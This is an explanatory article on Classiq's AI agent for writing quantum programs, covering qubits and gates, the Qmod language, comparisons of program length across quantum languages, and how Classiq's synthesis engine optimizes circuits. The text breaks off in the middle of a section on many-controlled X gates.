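# Classiq's Quantum AI Agent: from plain-language requests to quantum programs

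## What Classiq announced in April 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

The Classiq Quantum Agent is an AI system that writes programs for quantum computers. The user states a goal in ordinary language, a language model writes a structured description of a program, and a compiler (software that translates code into instructions a machine can carry out) turns the description into a quantum circuit. The Israeli software company Classiq announced the agent on 23 April 2026. In the press release, Classiq (2026) calls it "expert-level" and says it can guide and carry out complex quantum work in pharmaceuticals, finance, aerospace, the automotive industry and quantum error correction, a branch of quantum computing concerned with keeping calculations correct on faulty hardware.

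Nir Minerbi, Classiq's chief executive and co-founder, contrasted the agent with earlier tools, saying in the release that "AI in quantum computing has so far been limited to helping write code." He described Classiq's software as the only quantum stack designed for large language models to understand natively, and said that programs written on it will compile and run on real hardware. The release doesn't compare the software with other companies' products to support the word "only".

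Classiq claims four properties for what the agent produces:

- Structured and maintainable: a team can read the program, change it and go on using it.
- Validated and compilable: the compiler accepts the program. Classiq does not explain what else "validated" covers.
- Optimized for real hardware: the circuit respects the limits of actual machines.
- Hardware-agnostic: the same program can run on different makers' machines, including future ones.

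The company also says that the agent handles a whole project, which includes turning a problem from the user's field into a quantum model, designing an algorithm, optimizing the circuit, and revising the result in further rounds. Classiq credits the four properties to the platform underneath the agent, which it had been selling for years before the agent existed. Much of the evidence for or against them therefore concerns the compiler rather than the language model.

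The release omits several details a buyer would want. Classiq does not say which language model the agent uses, and it gives no price or terms of access. It reports no benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing the agent with a human programmer or a rival tool. It lists well-known customers but does not say that any of them has used the agent. Quantum Computing Report, a trade news site, wrote in its summary that the agent designs circuits for Monte Carlo simulations in finance and that the output is "guaranteed" to meet the target processor's requirements. Neither claim is in the release, so both are best read as the site's interpretation.

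The announcement's headline is "Classiq Certifies Expert-Level Quantum AI Agents for Real-World Applications". Certification normally means that someone, usually not the maker, has checked a product against a stated standard. The text below the headline mentions no certifying body, standard or test, and does not use the verb "certify" again. On this evidence, "expert-level" is Classiq's own description of its product.

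### The company

According to a December 2022 profile in Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, Minerbi founded Classiq in 2020 with Amir Naveh and Naveh's father Yehuda. Minerbi and Amir Naveh are veterans of the Israeli army's Talpiot technology unit, and Yehuda Naveh had left IBM after 20 years. The company's exhibitor entry for the German trade fair Hannover Messe explains that the founders did not think quantum computing could grow while people designed each circuit individually. Classiq sells access to a platform on which developers write programs in its language, Qmod, compile them and run them on various machines. In 2022 customers paid tens of thousands of dollars for an annual licence. The April release lists Rolls-Royce, Comcast, BMW, Intesa Sanpaolo and Mitsubishi Chemical as customers, and Globes' *Intel buys Israeli quantum computing co Classiq for $2.2b* (2026) adds Citibank,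 Deloitte and more than 600 academic clients. According to the same article, BMW used the platform to build simulations of vehicle dynamics, while HSBC, which is also an investor, built a fraud-detection application and Intesa Sanpaolo built one for pricing options. Classiq has raised about $200 million. Intel has agreed to buy the company, and Shilov (2026), in *Intel bets on Classiq acquisition*, expects the deal to close by the first half of 2027.

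Globes writes that Intesa Sanpaolo's application allows more profit per transaction. But in a Hebrew interview published four days after that article, in *20 Years of Promising Millions of Qubits* (Blizovsky, 2026), Minerbi said that quantum computing brings no applicable commercial value to anyone today. His statement deserves more weight because a chief executive has little reason to understate the worth of his own market. It also fits how Globes described the business in 2022, when customers were paying to start on software that they would use once the hardware was good enough. Most of the "real-world applications" in the headline are preparations of this kind.

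### Qubits, gates and one small circuit

A qubit is the unit of quantum information. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a weighted combination of the two until somebody measures it. The weights, called amplitudes, are complex numbers. *High-level quantum structured programs as quantum registers compositions* (Chamizo, Garcia-Alonso and Murillo, 2026) splits each amplitude into a size and a phase. The square of the size is the probability of measuring that outcome, so the squares must add up to 1. The phase doesn't affect that probability, but it determines whether two amplitudes reinforce or cancel when a later operation combines them. In the example below, the only phases are plus and minus signs.

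Several qubits have one amplitude for every pattern of 0s and 1s they could show. Two qubits have four amplitudes, ten have 1,024, and fifty have about a million billion. Measuring the qubits returns only one pattern, chosen at random according to the probabilities, and destroys the combination. To estimate the probabilities, one has to prepare and measure the same state many times. Popular accounts often describe a quantum computer as performing many operations simultaneously, as Globes did in its 2022 profile, and tend to leave out this limit on measurement. An algorithm is useful only if it arranges the amplitudes so that measurement is likely to return the wanted answer.

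Gates do the arranging. A gate is an elementary operation on one or a few qubits that changes the amplitudes and that another gate can undo. A quantum circuit is a sequence of gates, usually with a measurement at the end. The standard first example has two qubits and two gates, and it prepares what physicists call a Bell state. Both qubits start at 0. The Hadamard gate, written H, acts on the first qubit and splits its amplitude evenly between 0 and 1. The controlled-NOT gate, written CX, then flips the second qubit wherever the first is 1. The amplitudes of the four patterns change as follows, with the first qubit's value written first:

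| Step | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After H on the first qubit | 1/√2 | 0 | 1/√2 | 0 |
| After CX | 1/√2 | 0 | 0 | 1/√2 |

The square of 1/√2 is one half, so a measurement should give 00 half the time, 11 half the time, and never 01 or 10. The same example comes first in the list in Classiq's *Quantum Engineer Plugin*, the documentation for a later product that adds the company's tools to general coding agents. The request is for a Bell state, a run on a simulator (an ordinary computer that calculates what a quantum computer would do) and the measurement counts. In 2,048 runs, 11 came up 1,036 times and 00 came up 1,012 times. Each count is 12 away from an even split of 1,024, well within the typical deviation of about 23 for 2,048 tosses of a fair coin.

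Each qubit on its own is equally likely to be measured as 0 or 1, but the two results always match. The CX gate causes the match, and qubits in such a joint state are called entangled. If the circuit instead applied an H gate to each qubit and no CX gate, each of the four patterns would appear about a quarter of the time.

A circuit's width is the number of qubits it uses, and its depth is the number of successive layers of gates. Gates on different qubits can share a layer, but gates that use the same qubit must be in separate layers. The Bell circuit has width 2 and, not counting measurement, depth 2, because H and CX both use the first qubit.

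Both numbers matter because hardware is scarce and unreliable. *Quantum Circuits Are Just a Phase* (2025), a paper on programming languages, put the state of the art at hundreds of qubits that hold their state for microseconds, with gate error rates in the hundredths of a percent.

At an error rate of 0.05 percent per gate, a circuit of 1,000 gates runs without an error about 61 percent of the time, and a circuit of 10,000 gates less than 1 percent of the time. Even as hardware improves, a shorter circuit is more likely to run without an error on any given machine. In the Israel Innovation Authority's *communicating with a noisy computer*, Minerbi said that the same application might need hundreds of thousands of qubits, or only a few thousand after good optimization. He gave no example, and the Authority has invested in Classiq.

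### Helper qubits and why a program must clean them up

Larger quantum programs store intermediate results in helper qubits, also called ancillas or auxiliary qubits. An ordinary program can discard a temporary value and reuse the memory, but doing this in a quantum program can corrupt the result. The gates in the Bell circuit are enough to show how this happens.

Suppose the first qubit holds the calculation and the second is a helper. Consider first a program that applies H to the first qubit twice and leaves the helper alone. The first H splits the amplitude between 0 and 1. The second H splits each half again, and the part that goes from 1 to 1 gets a minus sign. The two contributions to 1 are 1/2 and −1/2, so they cancel. The two contributions to 0 add up to 1, so the qubit returns to 0 every time. This is interference, which quantum algorithms rely on to get rid of wrong answers.

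If the program applies CX between the two H gates, the helper takes on the first qubit's value. After the second H, the amplitudes are 1/2 for 00, 1/2 for 01, 1/2 for 10 and −1/2 for 11. The contributions to a 1 on the first qubit still have opposite signs, but they now belong to different patterns, 10 and 11, so they can't cancel. The first qubit comes out as 0 or 1 with equal chance, because the value left in the helper has spoiled the result even though nobody measured the helper.

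The remedy is to apply CX again before the last H. The second CX undoes the first, which returns the helper to 0 and restores the interference. This step, called uncomputation, also frees the helper for another use. *Qmod* (Vax, Emanuel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Classiq's own staff, describes uncomputation as often resource-intensive, since the reversal takes additional gates. A programmer working by hand has to keep track of every helper, decide when to clean it up, and weigh the extra depth against the qubits saved.

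### Why programming gate by gate is laborious

The Bell state takes two lines of gate code, `H(res[0])` and `CX(res[0], res[1])`, which are easy to write by hand. Larger programs are harder. The Toffoli gate, for example, flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Many machines cannot carry out this simple operation directly, and the usual textbook expansion has six CX gates and nine single-qubit gates. *Quantum Circuits Are Just a Phase* uses the Toffoli gate as an example of how such translation obscures what the programmer meant. Adding or comparing two numbers takes many gates of this sort, along with helper qubits for the carried digits.

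Code with one statement per gate is also hard to reuse. *Benchmarking Quantum Software Testing with Scalable Quantum Programs* (2026) contrasts such hard-coded programs with one in which the number of qubits is a variable, so the same code works for three qubits or thirty. That program prepares a GHZ state, which extends the Bell state to more qubits. When measured, the qubits all read 0 or all read 1.

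Vax and colleagues add that circuit-level code makes it hard to use hardware efficiently and to adapt a program to a different machine. Classiq sells a product meant to solve these problems, so its staff have an interest in describing them this way, but researchers elsewhere largely agree. Chamizo and colleagues, at the University of Extremadura in Spain, compare most current quantum programming to assembler, the low-level code that programmers of ordinary computers mostly stopped using decades ago, and call it error-prone for large problems. *Productive Quantum Programming Needs Better Abstract Machines* (2025) argues that most people without research training in physics still cannot program quantum computers productively. According to *Computer Science Challenges in Quantum Computing* (2026), programmers want languages that use the terms of the problem rather than those of the hardware.

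Whether a higher-level language also leads to better circuits is less settled. *Quantum Circuits Are Just a Phase* argues that a compiler that starts from a high-level description retains more of the programmer's intent and can find optimizations that can't be seen in a list of gates. Chamizo and colleagues warn that high-level constructs may turn into circuits too complex for present hardware. Both can be true of the same language, depending on the program and the compiler, and only measurements on actual circuits can show which effect is larger.

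### What separates an agent from code completion

Minerbi told the Israel Innovation Authority that today's quantum programming is like using punch cards, and that the goal is for people to describe a problem and leave the rest to automation. A high-level language automates some of the work, but someone still has to write the program in it. Classiq's agent is meant to automate that writing too.

A code-completion tool proposes the next few lines from what is already in the file. The programmer accepts or rejects them, runs the program, reads the error message and decides what to try next. An agent does much of this work itself. It is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call. It receives a goal, chooses an action, gets the result back as text and uses that to choose the next action, until it determines that the task is complete or stops without finishing. For the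 Bell-state request, the agent has to write the program, call the compiler, start the run on the simulator and report the counts. If the compiler rejects the program, the agent can read the error and try again.

In Classiq's documentation, a "model" is a description, written in Qmod, of what a quantum program should do, not the language model that writes it. The "synthesis engine" is the compiler, and the "backend" is the simulator or quantum computer that runs the finished circuit. A "skill" is a packaged set of instructions that a coding agent loads for one kind of task, such as writing a Qmod model or interpreting results. An "MCP server" is a program that offers tools or documents to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

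On its product page, Classiq gives four reasons why general AI tools do badly at quantum programming: language models have had little good quantum code to learn from, the field changes fast and old examples often stop working, efficient code depends on the details of the hardware, and quantum algorithms follow no repeatable patterns. The first two are plausible, and up-to-date documents and examples should help with both. On Classiq's platform, the compiler largely handles the third. The fourth is hard to reconcile with the company's other statements. The same page advertises a library of ready-made quantum algorithms for the agent to use, and Vax and colleagues call one pattern, in which a program computes something, uses it and then reverses the computation, "ubiquitous".

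Code completion is also a rather easy comparison for Classiq to win, because by 2026 general coding agents could already write files, run programs and respond to errors. The Quantum Engineer plugin works inside four of these agents (Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Copilot), and Classiq supplies the skills, an MCP server and access to the synthesis engine. A fairer test of what Classiq adds would give the same coding agent the same quantum task with and without those parts.

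## Qmod, the language in which the agent writes

Classiq's agent writes in Qmod, the same language the company's customers use when they program by hand. A Qmod program specifies what a calculation should produce, and the compiler determines which gates to use. In its language documentation, Classiq calls this describing the "functional intent" of an algorithm.

Vax and colleagues designed Qmod to separate what a program computes from the circuit that computes it. For example, several known circuits add two numbers, and they differ in how many helper qubits and layers of gates they need. A programmer working at the gate level has to choose one of them. In Qmod, the programmer writes only `x + y`, so the compiler can use a circuit with fewer helper qubits on one machine and one with fewer layers on another.

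Programmers don't have to use Qmod that way, because it also accepts individual gates. For example, the Bell-state program in Classiq's plugin documentation is written in Qmod but specifies both of its gates and leaves few choices to the compiler.

Programmers can write Qmod in its own syntax or in Python, and Classiq's software converts either form into the other. A graphical editor supports part of the language. Running the Python version builds a description of the program, which then goes to the compiler, but doesn't perform the quantum calculation. The examples below use the Python version, in which assignment is written `|=` because a library can't redefine Python's ordinary equals sign.

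### Variables, functions and conditions

A quantum variable is a name for a group of qubits, with a type that determines how to read them. `QBit` is a single qubit and `QNum` is a number. Arrays and structures group several variables under one name. A `QNum` has a size in qubits and can also have a sign and binary digits after the point. Classiq's *Quantum Types* gives the example of four qubits that hold the pattern 1101. They represent 13 if declared as an unsigned integer, but −1.5 if declared as a signed number with one binary digit after the point.

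Programmers of ordinary computers seldom think about how many bits a number needs, because the hardware gives every number 64 regardless. Qubits are scarce on quantum hardware, so Vax and colleagues made the size of each number adjustable in steps of one qubit.

A variable has no qubits until the program initializes it, either with the `allocate` statement, which supplies qubits set to 0, or with an assignment, which stores a result. Assigning one quantum variable to another doesn't produce an independent copy, because quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown state. If `x` is a qubit in an equal combination of 0 and 1, `y |= x` entangles the two in a Bell state.

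Functions package operations for reuse. Execution starts at the function `main`, and the machine measures that function's output variables at the end. A function can work on an array of any length. For example, `hadamard_transform` applies an H gate to every qubit it receives. Functions can also take other functions as inputs. Vax and colleagues define one that flips the sign of the amplitude wherever a condition supplied by the caller holds.

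The `control` statement is the quantum counterpart of "if". In an example from Classiq's *Expressions*, `n` is a three-qubit number in an equal combination of 0 to 7 and `q` is a qubit set to 0. The line `control(n > 4, lambda: X(q))` flips `q` wherever `n` is 5, 6 or 7. (X is the gate that flips a qubit, and Python's `lambda:` wraps code to be run later.) An ordinary "if" would take one branch or the other, but `control` applies the flip to three of the eight parts of the combination. Measuring `q` therefore gives 1 with probability 3/8, and whenever it does, measuring `n` gives a value above 4.

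### Computing a value, using it and cleaning up

A program often works out a condition such as `n > 4` in a helper qubit, which it then has to uncompute. Qmod's `within_apply` statement handles this. It has two blocks of code. The circuit carries out the "within" block, then the "apply" block, then the reverse of the "within" block:

```python
aux = QBit()
within_apply(
    within=lambda: assign(n > 1, aux),           # compute the condition
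    apply=lambda: control(aux, lambda: X(res)),  # use it
)                                                # the compiler adds the reversal
```

After the statement, `aux` is back at 0 and its qubit can be reused. In mathematical notation, the pattern is U†VU, where U calculates a result, V uses it and U† reverses the calculation.

The reversal works only if the "within" block doesn't put the helper into a new combination of values and the "apply" block doesn't change the helper's value. In their paper, Vax and colleagues stated these as conditions the program had to satisfy. The compiler began checking them in November 2025, according to Classiq's *0.97.0* release notes (2025). The same release made the cleanup automatic for local variables, which exist only inside one function, so many programs no longer need `within_apply`.

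Classiq's *Uncomputation* states the rules using two definitions. An operation is a permutation if it turns each pattern of 0s and 1s into another pattern, possibly with a change of phase. X is a permutation and H is not. A use of a variable is "const" if it changes at most the phases. If the compiler is to clean up a local variable, only permutations may act on that variable, and every use of it inside an "apply" block must be const.

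The compiler rejects, for example, a program that makes a Bell pair, returns one qubit and keeps the other as a local variable. The local qubit has been through an H gate, so the compiler can't bring it back to 0 by reversing an ordinary calculation. In a gate-level program, the same mistake would produce wrong statistics without an error message.

Programmers can switch the checks off, and sometimes they need to. For example, a standard Toffoli circuit is a permutation as a whole but uses H gates inside, and Classiq says that checking the combined effect of arbitrary code doesn't scale. Programmers can also use a `free` statement to promise that a variable is already at 0. Classiq's *Quantum Variables* warns that the compiler doesn't verify this promise and that a false one leads to undefined behavior. A program that switches off the checks or uses `free` can therefore compile even if it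 fails to return a helper variable to 0.

### Three ways to evaluate an expression

Vax and colleagues gave Qmod three modes of arithmetic, which store the value of an expression in qubits, in a phase or in an amplitude. In the formulas below, |x⟩ stands for qubits that hold the value x, and f is the expression that the program evaluates.

Digital mode is closest to ordinary arithmetic. It writes the result into a fresh set of qubits and leaves the inputs as they were:

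|x⟩|0⟩ → |x⟩|f(x)⟩

```python
res |= 0.25*a*b + 1.5
```

In the paper's example, `a` is 3 and `b` is an equal combination of −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Measuring `res` gives 0.75, 1.125, 1.5 or 1.875 with equal probability. The program doesn't specify the size of `res`. From the types of `a` and `b`, the compiler calculates that the result can't exceed 1.875 and needs three binary digits after the point, so it reserves four qubits.

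This works neatly because 0.25 has a short binary form. The decimal 0.3 does not, and storing it as precisely as an ordinary computer does would typically take 53 binary digits. Qmod therefore has a precision limit that the user can set, and the compiler cuts off the digits beyond it. Assignments can also update an existing variable instead of creating one. The variable's size then stays fixed, and a sum that is too large wraps around. Classiq's *Assignment* gives the example of a three-qubit number that goes from 3.5 to 0.5 when the program adds 1.

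Phase mode needs no qubits for the result. It turns the phase of each value of x by an angle proportional to f(x), with a multiplier θ that the programmer chooses:

|x⟩ → e^(iθf(x)) |x⟩

```python
phase(x**2, pi/4)
```

If `x` is an equal combination of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the angles are 0, π/4, π and 9π/4. The last is a full turn plus π/4, so 1 and 3 end up with the same phase. Measuring `x` immediately afterwards would still give each value a quarter of the time. Classiq restricts this mode to polynomials, which rules out comparisons such as `x > 2`.

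Vax and colleagues get around the restriction by combining phase mode with digital mode. Their example is a knapsack problem with up to seven items of type A, each with value 3 and weight 2, and up to three of type B, each with value 5 and weight 3. The total weight may not exceed 12. The central step of the program is this:

```python
within_apply(
    # digital: is the load light enough?
    within=lambda: assign(2*a + 3*b <= 12, aux),
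    # phase: if so, turn by an angle set by its value
    apply=lambda: control(aux, lambda: phase(-(3*a + 5*b), gamma)),
)
```

The rest of the algorithm alternates this step with one that mixes the candidate answers, and an ordinary computer tunes the angles until good loads come up often. Overweight loads get no phase, so they score the same as an empty knapsack. The best load is three of A and two of B, worth 19. The 32 possible combinations are few enough to check by hand, so the example illustrates the notation without demonstrating any advantage of quantum computing.

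Amplitude mode uses one extra qubit, the indicator, and makes f(x) the amplitude with which the indicator is 1. The values of f must lie between −1 and 1:

|x⟩|0⟩ → |x⟩ ( √(1 − f(x)²) |0⟩ + f(x) |1⟩ )

```python
assign_amplitude_table(lookup_table(f, x), x, ind)
```

The amplitude for measuring 1 is f(x), so the probability is f(x) squared. Vax and colleagues confuse the two in their own example. They approximate the hyperbolic tangent of 0.8125, which is 0.671, and write that the indicator will be measured as 1 with about that probability, but by their formula 0.671 is the amplitude. The polynomial in their code gives an amplitude of 0.681, so the probability is about 0.46.

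When `x` is a combination of many values, the chance of reading 1 is the probability-weighted average of f(x)² over those values. Monte Carlo methods in finance estimate such averages, and Vax and colleagues name Monte Carlo integration as one use of the mode.

The code above differs from the paper's, in which the programmer wrote the formula directly in a statement called `assign_amplitude`. The November 2025 release marked that statement as obsolete, and the current list in Classiq's *Operations* no longer includes it. Its main replacement uses a table that an ordinary computer fills in beforehand, with one entry for every value `x` can take. Five qubits need 32 entries, and thirty need more than a billion. Another function, `assign_amplitude_poly_sin`, avoids the table but encodes only the sine of a polynomial. The digital and phase modes still accept expressions directly, but the amplitude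 mode is now more limited than the paper describes. The paper's listing is therefore outdated, and Classiq says outdated examples hinder language models.

### One sum in Qmod and in gates

The plugin documentation includes a request for a program that puts a one-qubit integer into superposition, sets a second integer to 2, adds them and runs the result. The body of the program that the agent generated has four lines:

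```python
allocate(1, x)   # one qubit, set to 0
H(x)             # x is now an equal combination of 0 and 1
y |= 2           # the compiler chooses the size of y
z |= x + y       # the compiler chooses the size of z and the adder
```

After the second line, `x` has amplitude 1/√2 for both 0 and 1. After the last line, the three variables together have amplitude 1/√2 for both (0, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 3). In 2,048 runs on the simulator, Classiq got `x` = 0 with `z` = 2 in 1,049 runs and `x` = 1 with `z` = 3 in 999, an ordinary deviation from an even split. No other combination appeared because `z` is entangled with `x`.

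Qiskit, IBM's widely used Python toolkit, lets the programmer place each gate. A program for the same sum could look like this:

```python
qc = QuantumCircuit(6)   # qubit 0 is x; 1-2 are y; 3-5 are z, lowest digit first
qc.h(0)                  # x is an equal combination of 0 and 1
qc.x(2)                  # y is 2
qc.ccx(0, 1, 4)          # carry from the lowest digits
qc.ccx(2, 4, 5)          # carry into the highest digit
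qc.cx(2, 4)              # middle digit of z
qc.cx(0, 3)              # lowest digit of z, from x
qc.cx(1, 3)              # lowest digit of z, from y
qc.measure_all()
```

The Qiskit programmer has to decide how many qubits each number gets, which qubit holds which digit, how to handle carries and in what order to apply the gates. If the line for the middle digit came before the second carry, the circuit would be wrong for some inputs. The results come back as strings such as 011101, which the programmer has to split into `z` = 3, `y` = 2 and `x` = 1. On a machine without a Toffoli gate (`ccx`), the textbook expansion turns these seven gates into 35. To widen `x` to three qubits, a Qmod programmer would change two lines, while the Qiskit programmer would need a new circuit.

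Gate-level work has an advantage here too. Because `y` is always 2, adding 0 or 1 to it never produces a carry. A programmer who notices this can use just two qubits for `z` and write the sum with one CX gate and one X gate. A compiler matches this only if it finds the same shortcut, which depends on the synthesis engine, not the language.

The comparison is also a little unfair to Qiskit, whose library has ready-made adders and multipliers. Vax and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the programmer still has to choose among them, set the sizes of all intermediate results and clean up the helper qubits. This is little work for a single sum, but it soon becomes most of the program for an expression like `0.25*a*b + 1.5` or a condition with several comparisons.

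### Other high-level languages, and the claim to be first

Qmod is easiest to compare with Qiskit's gate-level style. Qmod aims to spare programmers from working with individual gates, as do Q#, which Microsoft developed, and Qrisp, which runs inside Python.

| | Gate-level Qiskit | Q# | Qrisp | Qmod |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding two quantum numbers | Gates or a library adder | Library operation | Expression | Expression |
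| Size of the result | Programmer sets it | Programmer sets it | Programmer sets it | Compiler infers it |
| Cleaning up helpers | By hand | Automatic in a within/apply block | Automatic on request | Automatic for local variables, or in a within-apply block |

The rows on addition and size follow Vax and colleagues, who described the languages as of early 2025. Although they work for Classiq, they call Qrisp "similar in spirit" to Qmod and credit it with arithmetic modulo any number, which quantum factoring algorithms need. Qmod's modulo operator still works only for powers of 2. In Qmod's favor, they report that Qrisp couldn't multiply a quantum number by a non-integer constant.

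Other quantum languages also have cleanup constructs. Microsoft's Q# documentation describes a statement with the same two blocks, also named `within` and `apply`, and the same automatic reversal. In Qrisp, programmers can label a function to have all its local quantum variables cleaned up using Unqomp, a method from ETH Zürich.

Long before Qmod did, Q# supported programs that measure a qubit partway through and use the result to choose the next step. *Q#* (2018), a paper presenting the language, says that several earlier languages could not express "repeat-until-success" algorithms, which try an operation until a measurement shows that it has worked. Qmod gained initial support for such measurements, and for decisions based on them, in the November 2025 release.

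Qmod is not the first high-level quantum programming language by any usual meaning of "high-level", although Classiq (2024) announced it in a July 2024 press release as "The First High-Level Language for Quantum Programming". *LIQUi|>* (2014), a paper about another quantum language, describes QCL as a C-style language for structured quantum programming and Quipper, which dates from 2013, as a language for high-level programming of large quantum computations. The full title of the 2018 Q# paper describes Q# as a "high-level domain-specific language". Silq followed in 2020 with automatic uncomputation, and Packt's *Control flow in Silq* shows it applying a controlled gate through an ordinary `if` and `else`.

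Vax and colleagues write that Qmod draws on earlier high-level languages, and they cite Quipper, Q# and Silq. In April 2025, nine months after the press release, Classiq wrote on its blog that several high-level quantum languages existed. Vax and colleagues make a smaller claim than the press release does. To their knowledge, no other language at the time both had built-in arithmetic in phases and amplitudes and left the gates to the compiler. That is much more plausible, although Classiq has since moved the amplitude arithmetic into library functions.

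### Does Qmod make programs shorter?

In the same 2024 press release, Nir Minerbi said Qmod would in some cases need "perhaps five lines of code instead of the traditional 100". Vax and colleagues don't test this claim, and leave measured comparisons with other languages to future work.

*Is Productivity in Quantum Programming Equivalent to Expressiveness?* (Corrales-Garro, Valerio-Ramírez and Núñez-Corrales, 2025) compares programs for four standard teaching algorithms in six languages, including Google's Cirq and quAPL, which builds on the older language APL. Two of the researchers are at Cenfotec University in Costa Rica and one is at the University of Illinois, and none lists a connection with Classiq. The table gives their line counts, excluding blanks and comments, and adds averages with and without Grover's search algorithm.

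| Language | Deutsch-Jozsa | Bernstein-Vazirani | Simon | Grover | Average | Average without Grover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qmod | 29 | 25 | 15 | 9 | 19.5 | 23.0 |
| Qrisp | 21 | 15 | 19 | 39 | 23.5 | 18.3 |
| Qiskit | 23 | 15 | 26 | 44 | 27.0 | 21.3 |
| Cirq | 24 | 17 | 26 | 44 | 27.8 | 22.3 |
| quAPL | 35 | 20 | 19 | 44 | 29.5 | 24.7 |
| Q# | 33 | 27 | 30 | 56 | 36.5 | 30.0 |

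Qmod has the lowest average only because of its program for Grover's algorithm. Without that program, it drops to fourth, behind Qrisp, Qiskit and Cirq. Corrales-Garro and colleagues suspect that Qmod has special abstractions for Grover. Classiq's library contains a ready-made Grover operator, and a line count excludes the code inside library functions. Even in this best case, Qmod's program is about a fifth as long as Qiskit's, whereas Minerbi suggested a twentieth. Qmod's programs for Deutsch-Jozsa and Bernstein-Vazirani are longer than Qiskit's.

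The researchers also measured cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program, which rises with every branch and loop. Qmod again has the lowest average, 3.5 against 4 for Qiskit and Qrisp. It again loses that lead when Grover is excluded, with an average of 4 against 2.7.

The remaining measure, Halstead effort, is more favorable to Qmod. It estimates how much mental work a program takes by multiplying the program's volume by its difficulty. Both are calculated from operators (symbols and commands that do something) and operands (the things they act on). Volume is the total number of operators and operands, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones. Difficulty is half the number of distinct operators, multiplied by the average number of times each operand appears. Qmod averages about 12,800, Qrisp 38,900, Qiskit 39,900 and quAPL, the highest,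 75,800. The paper gives these scores only as averages over the four algorithms, so it isn't clear how much of the gap also comes from Grover.

A bigger problem is that the programs came from different sources. Corrales-Garro and colleagues wrote the Qiskit, Cirq, Qrisp and Q# versions themselves and describe their quality as that of intermediate users. They took the Qmod and quAPL versions from libraries that the languages' developers had published. The Qmod scores may therefore partly reflect Classiq's experience in writing Qmod. The tasks also use only three or four main qubits each and contain little of the numerical arithmetic for which Vax and colleagues designed Qmod.

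Corrales-Garro and colleagues conclude that expressiveness and productivity are related but not equivalent. They measured only the text of the programs and didn't observe programmers at work or compare the resulting circuits. I expect Qmod to do better on a task like the knapsack problem, where its expressions replace a lot of gate code, but the study didn't include such a task.

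## How the synthesis engine turns a model into a circuit

A Qmod program usually leaves the choice of gates open, so the size of the finished circuit depends on Classiq's compiler, the synthesis engine. *Design and synthesis of scalable quantum programs* (Goldfriend, Reichental and colleagues, 2024), written entirely by Classiq employees, is the most detailed published account of the engine. The word "synthesis" and much of the method come from chip design, where engineers describe what a chip should do and software works out the circuitry. Classiq changed the compiler's architecture in July 2026, so some details of the search described below may have changed too.

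### What "optimized" means

The engine takes in a model, constraints and an objective, and returns a circuit. A constraint is a limit the circuit has to respect, and the objective is a quantity to make as small as possible. This request, adapted from Classiq's *Quantum Program Constraints*, asks for the shallowest circuit that uses at most 20 qubits:

```python
constraints = Constraints(
    max_width=20,
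    optimization_parameter=OptimizationParameter.DEPTH,
)
qprog = synthesize(main, constraints=constraints)
```

The objective can also be width or the number of CX gates. The CX count matters because two-qubit gates tend to be the most error-prone. "Optimized" therefore means the engine has tried to minimize one quantity, which may make the others worse.

Classiq's *Synthesis Tutorial* shows this with a program that puts a three-qubit number `x` into an equal combination of 0 to 7 and computes x² + 1. Optimizing for depth gives 171 layers and 16 qubits, while optimizing for width gives 199 layers and 9 qubits. Nine is the fewest possible, since `x` takes three qubits and the largest result, 50, takes six. A 12-qubit machine could run only the 9-qubit circuit, but on a machine with at least 16 qubits, the shallower circuit would probably be better.

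If the user sets neither a constraint nor an objective, the engine described in the 2024 paper reuses as many qubits as it can and picks implementations with a moderate number of helper qubits. Goldfriend and colleagues say the result should make sense to an expert, which is a reasonable aim but can't be measured.

Users could also cap depth and gate counts until March 2026, when Classiq removed both limits, according to its *Release Notes* (2026). Maximum width is the only cap left in the current instructions, though Classiq still advertises constraints on gate count and depth on its technology page. Someone whose machine can run only 700 gates now has to ask the engine to minimize the gate count, then check whether the result is within that limit.

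### How the engine searches

The engine first turns the program into a graph of function calls that records which calls need the results of others. Many functions consist of calls to smaller functions, so the engine expands them into those calls. If a function can be expanded in several ways, the engine chooses one as part of its search. The expansion stops at functions implemented as fixed circuits. For each of these, the engine has a list of possible circuits, with the helper qubits, depth and gate count of each.

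An illustration in the paper has two options for one function. It can use no helpers, 800 CX gates and 1,500 layers, or four helpers, 115 CX gates and 300 layers. Suppose a program calls this function twice, on two separate groups of five qubits, and the objective is least depth. The best choice then depends on the width limit:

| Width limit | Best choice | Qubits used | Depth | CX gates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
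| 10 to 13 | No helpers, both calls at once | 10 | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| 14 to 17 | Four shared helpers, one call after the other | 14 | 600 | 230 |
| 18 or more | Four helpers for each call, both at once | 18 | 300 | 230 |

Going from 13 qubits to 14 makes room for the four helpers, and the depth falls by more than half even though the second call must now wait for the first to release them. If the objective were to minimize CX gates, 14 qubits would be enough.

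A person can work this out for two calls, but 50 calls with four options each have about 10³⁰ combinations, before counting the possible orders and ways to share helpers. The engine makes one decision at a time: which call comes next, how many helpers it gets, what depth and gate count it has, and which released qubits it reuses. When the decisions so far break a constraint, it goes back to an earlier decision and tries another value.

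The engine saves most of its time by ruling out options early. In one of the paper's examples, two quantities can each be 1,500, 2,000 or 3,000, and their sum may not exceed 3,500. Neither can be 3,000, because the other is at least 1,500, so the engine drops that value without trying it. If it then sets one quantity to 2,000, the other must be 1,500. The engine also avoids testing equivalent orders. Ten H gates on ten different qubits have the same effect in any of their 3,628,800 possible orders, so the engine adds artificial dependencies that leave only one order to check.

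The engine optimizes for the objective using a method called branch and bound. It starts with some quick guesses, such as a circuit built to be as narrow as possible, so that it has a bound to beat early. If the objective is to minimize depth and the engine finds a valid circuit of depth 500, it then requires a depth below 500 and keeps searching. When it can't find anything better, it returns the last circuit it found.

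### What one more qubit can save

The many-controlled X gate is a real example of a single qubit making a large difference. It extends the Toffoli gate to any number of controls and flips its target only if every control is 1. With 20 controls, it acts on 21 qubits.

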